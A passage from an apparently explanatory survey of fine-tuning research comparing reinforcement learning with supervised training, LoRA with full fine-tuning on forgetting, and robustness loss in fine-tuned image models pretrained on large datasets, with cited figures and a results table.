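A model can fit every training example by reading a king's value from the instructions or by using the shortcut of always counting it as 10. Neither the reward nor the written solutions distinguish between these rules. Reinforcement learning may have preserved the rule of reading the instructions because the model practised on its own solutions, which may already have followed them. In text navigation, the supervised model failed almost completely, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions whatever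 the instructions said.

The gains in the card game were only three or four points, and the model still failed most of the time. The model also needed some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning so that it would produce answers in a usable format. The comparison is therefore only between two ways of continuing training after that initial fine-tuning.

The gap may also depend on the supervised data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after supervised training on another model's solutions than after reinforcement learning.

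### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts the form of a change directly, so we might expect it to preserve more of the original model. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, then tested it on common sense and school science. After training on programming instructions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on those tests, and the model with a rank-64 LoRA adapter averaged 50.9%.

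Part of the reason is that the smaller adapter learned less. It solved about 42% of the programming problems, compared with about 50% for full fine-tuning. A rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less, but in mathematics it forgot almost as much. When the models were trained on mathematical web pages instead of instructions, full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on GSM8K and the best adapter reached 20.3%, and both forgot about the same amount.

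At rank 256, an adapter for this model has about 640 million trained numbers, or 10 billion bits at 16 bits each, so it is not a short description. The results are evidence about restricting the form of a change, but they are little evidence about changes of a few hundred bits.

The number of trained parameters doesn't determine the size of the change either. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that the size depends mainly on a scaling factor, α, not on the rank. It also cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's word probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, which would fit the link between output change and forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods did equally well on the new task, but that some choices of α and learning rate made it forget more at nearly the same accuracy.

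### When the most robust models lose the most

The clearest contrary results come from Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. They fine-tuned image models separately on each of eight changed versions of ImageNet and measured the change in average accuracy on the other seven. A model pretrained only on ImageNet gained 1.3 points. A model of the same design pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, started out more robust but lost 38.1 points.

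The loss grew with the amount of pretraining data. For a smaller CLIP design, it was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. This resembles the finding by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining can make language models easier to damage. Small fine-tuning datasets made the problem worse.

The next table gives the change in points for the LAION-2B model. In the first results column, the model had already trained on ImageNet and kept the last layer from that training. In the second, it used CLIP's classifier, which is built from the class names.

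| Method | Last layer from ImageNet | Classifier built from text |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −38.1 | −37.4 |
| LoRA | −3.6 | −52.5 |
| WiSE-FT | −21.6 | −23.2 |
| Last layer, then every weight | −37.1 | – |
| Last layer only | −2.0 | – |

The two-stage remedy barely helped, which makes sense because the last layer did not start out random. The mechanism that Kumar and colleagues describe therefore can't be the main cause of this loss.

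LoRA prevented most of the damage with one classifier, but with the other, which was built from text, it lost more robustness than full fine-tuning in seven of the nine models that Hwang and colleagues tested. So training fewer parameters did not by itself protect robustness. Changing the optimiser and lowering the learning rate reduced the robustness lost in full fine-tuning from 38.1 points to 4.8, even though training could still change every weight.
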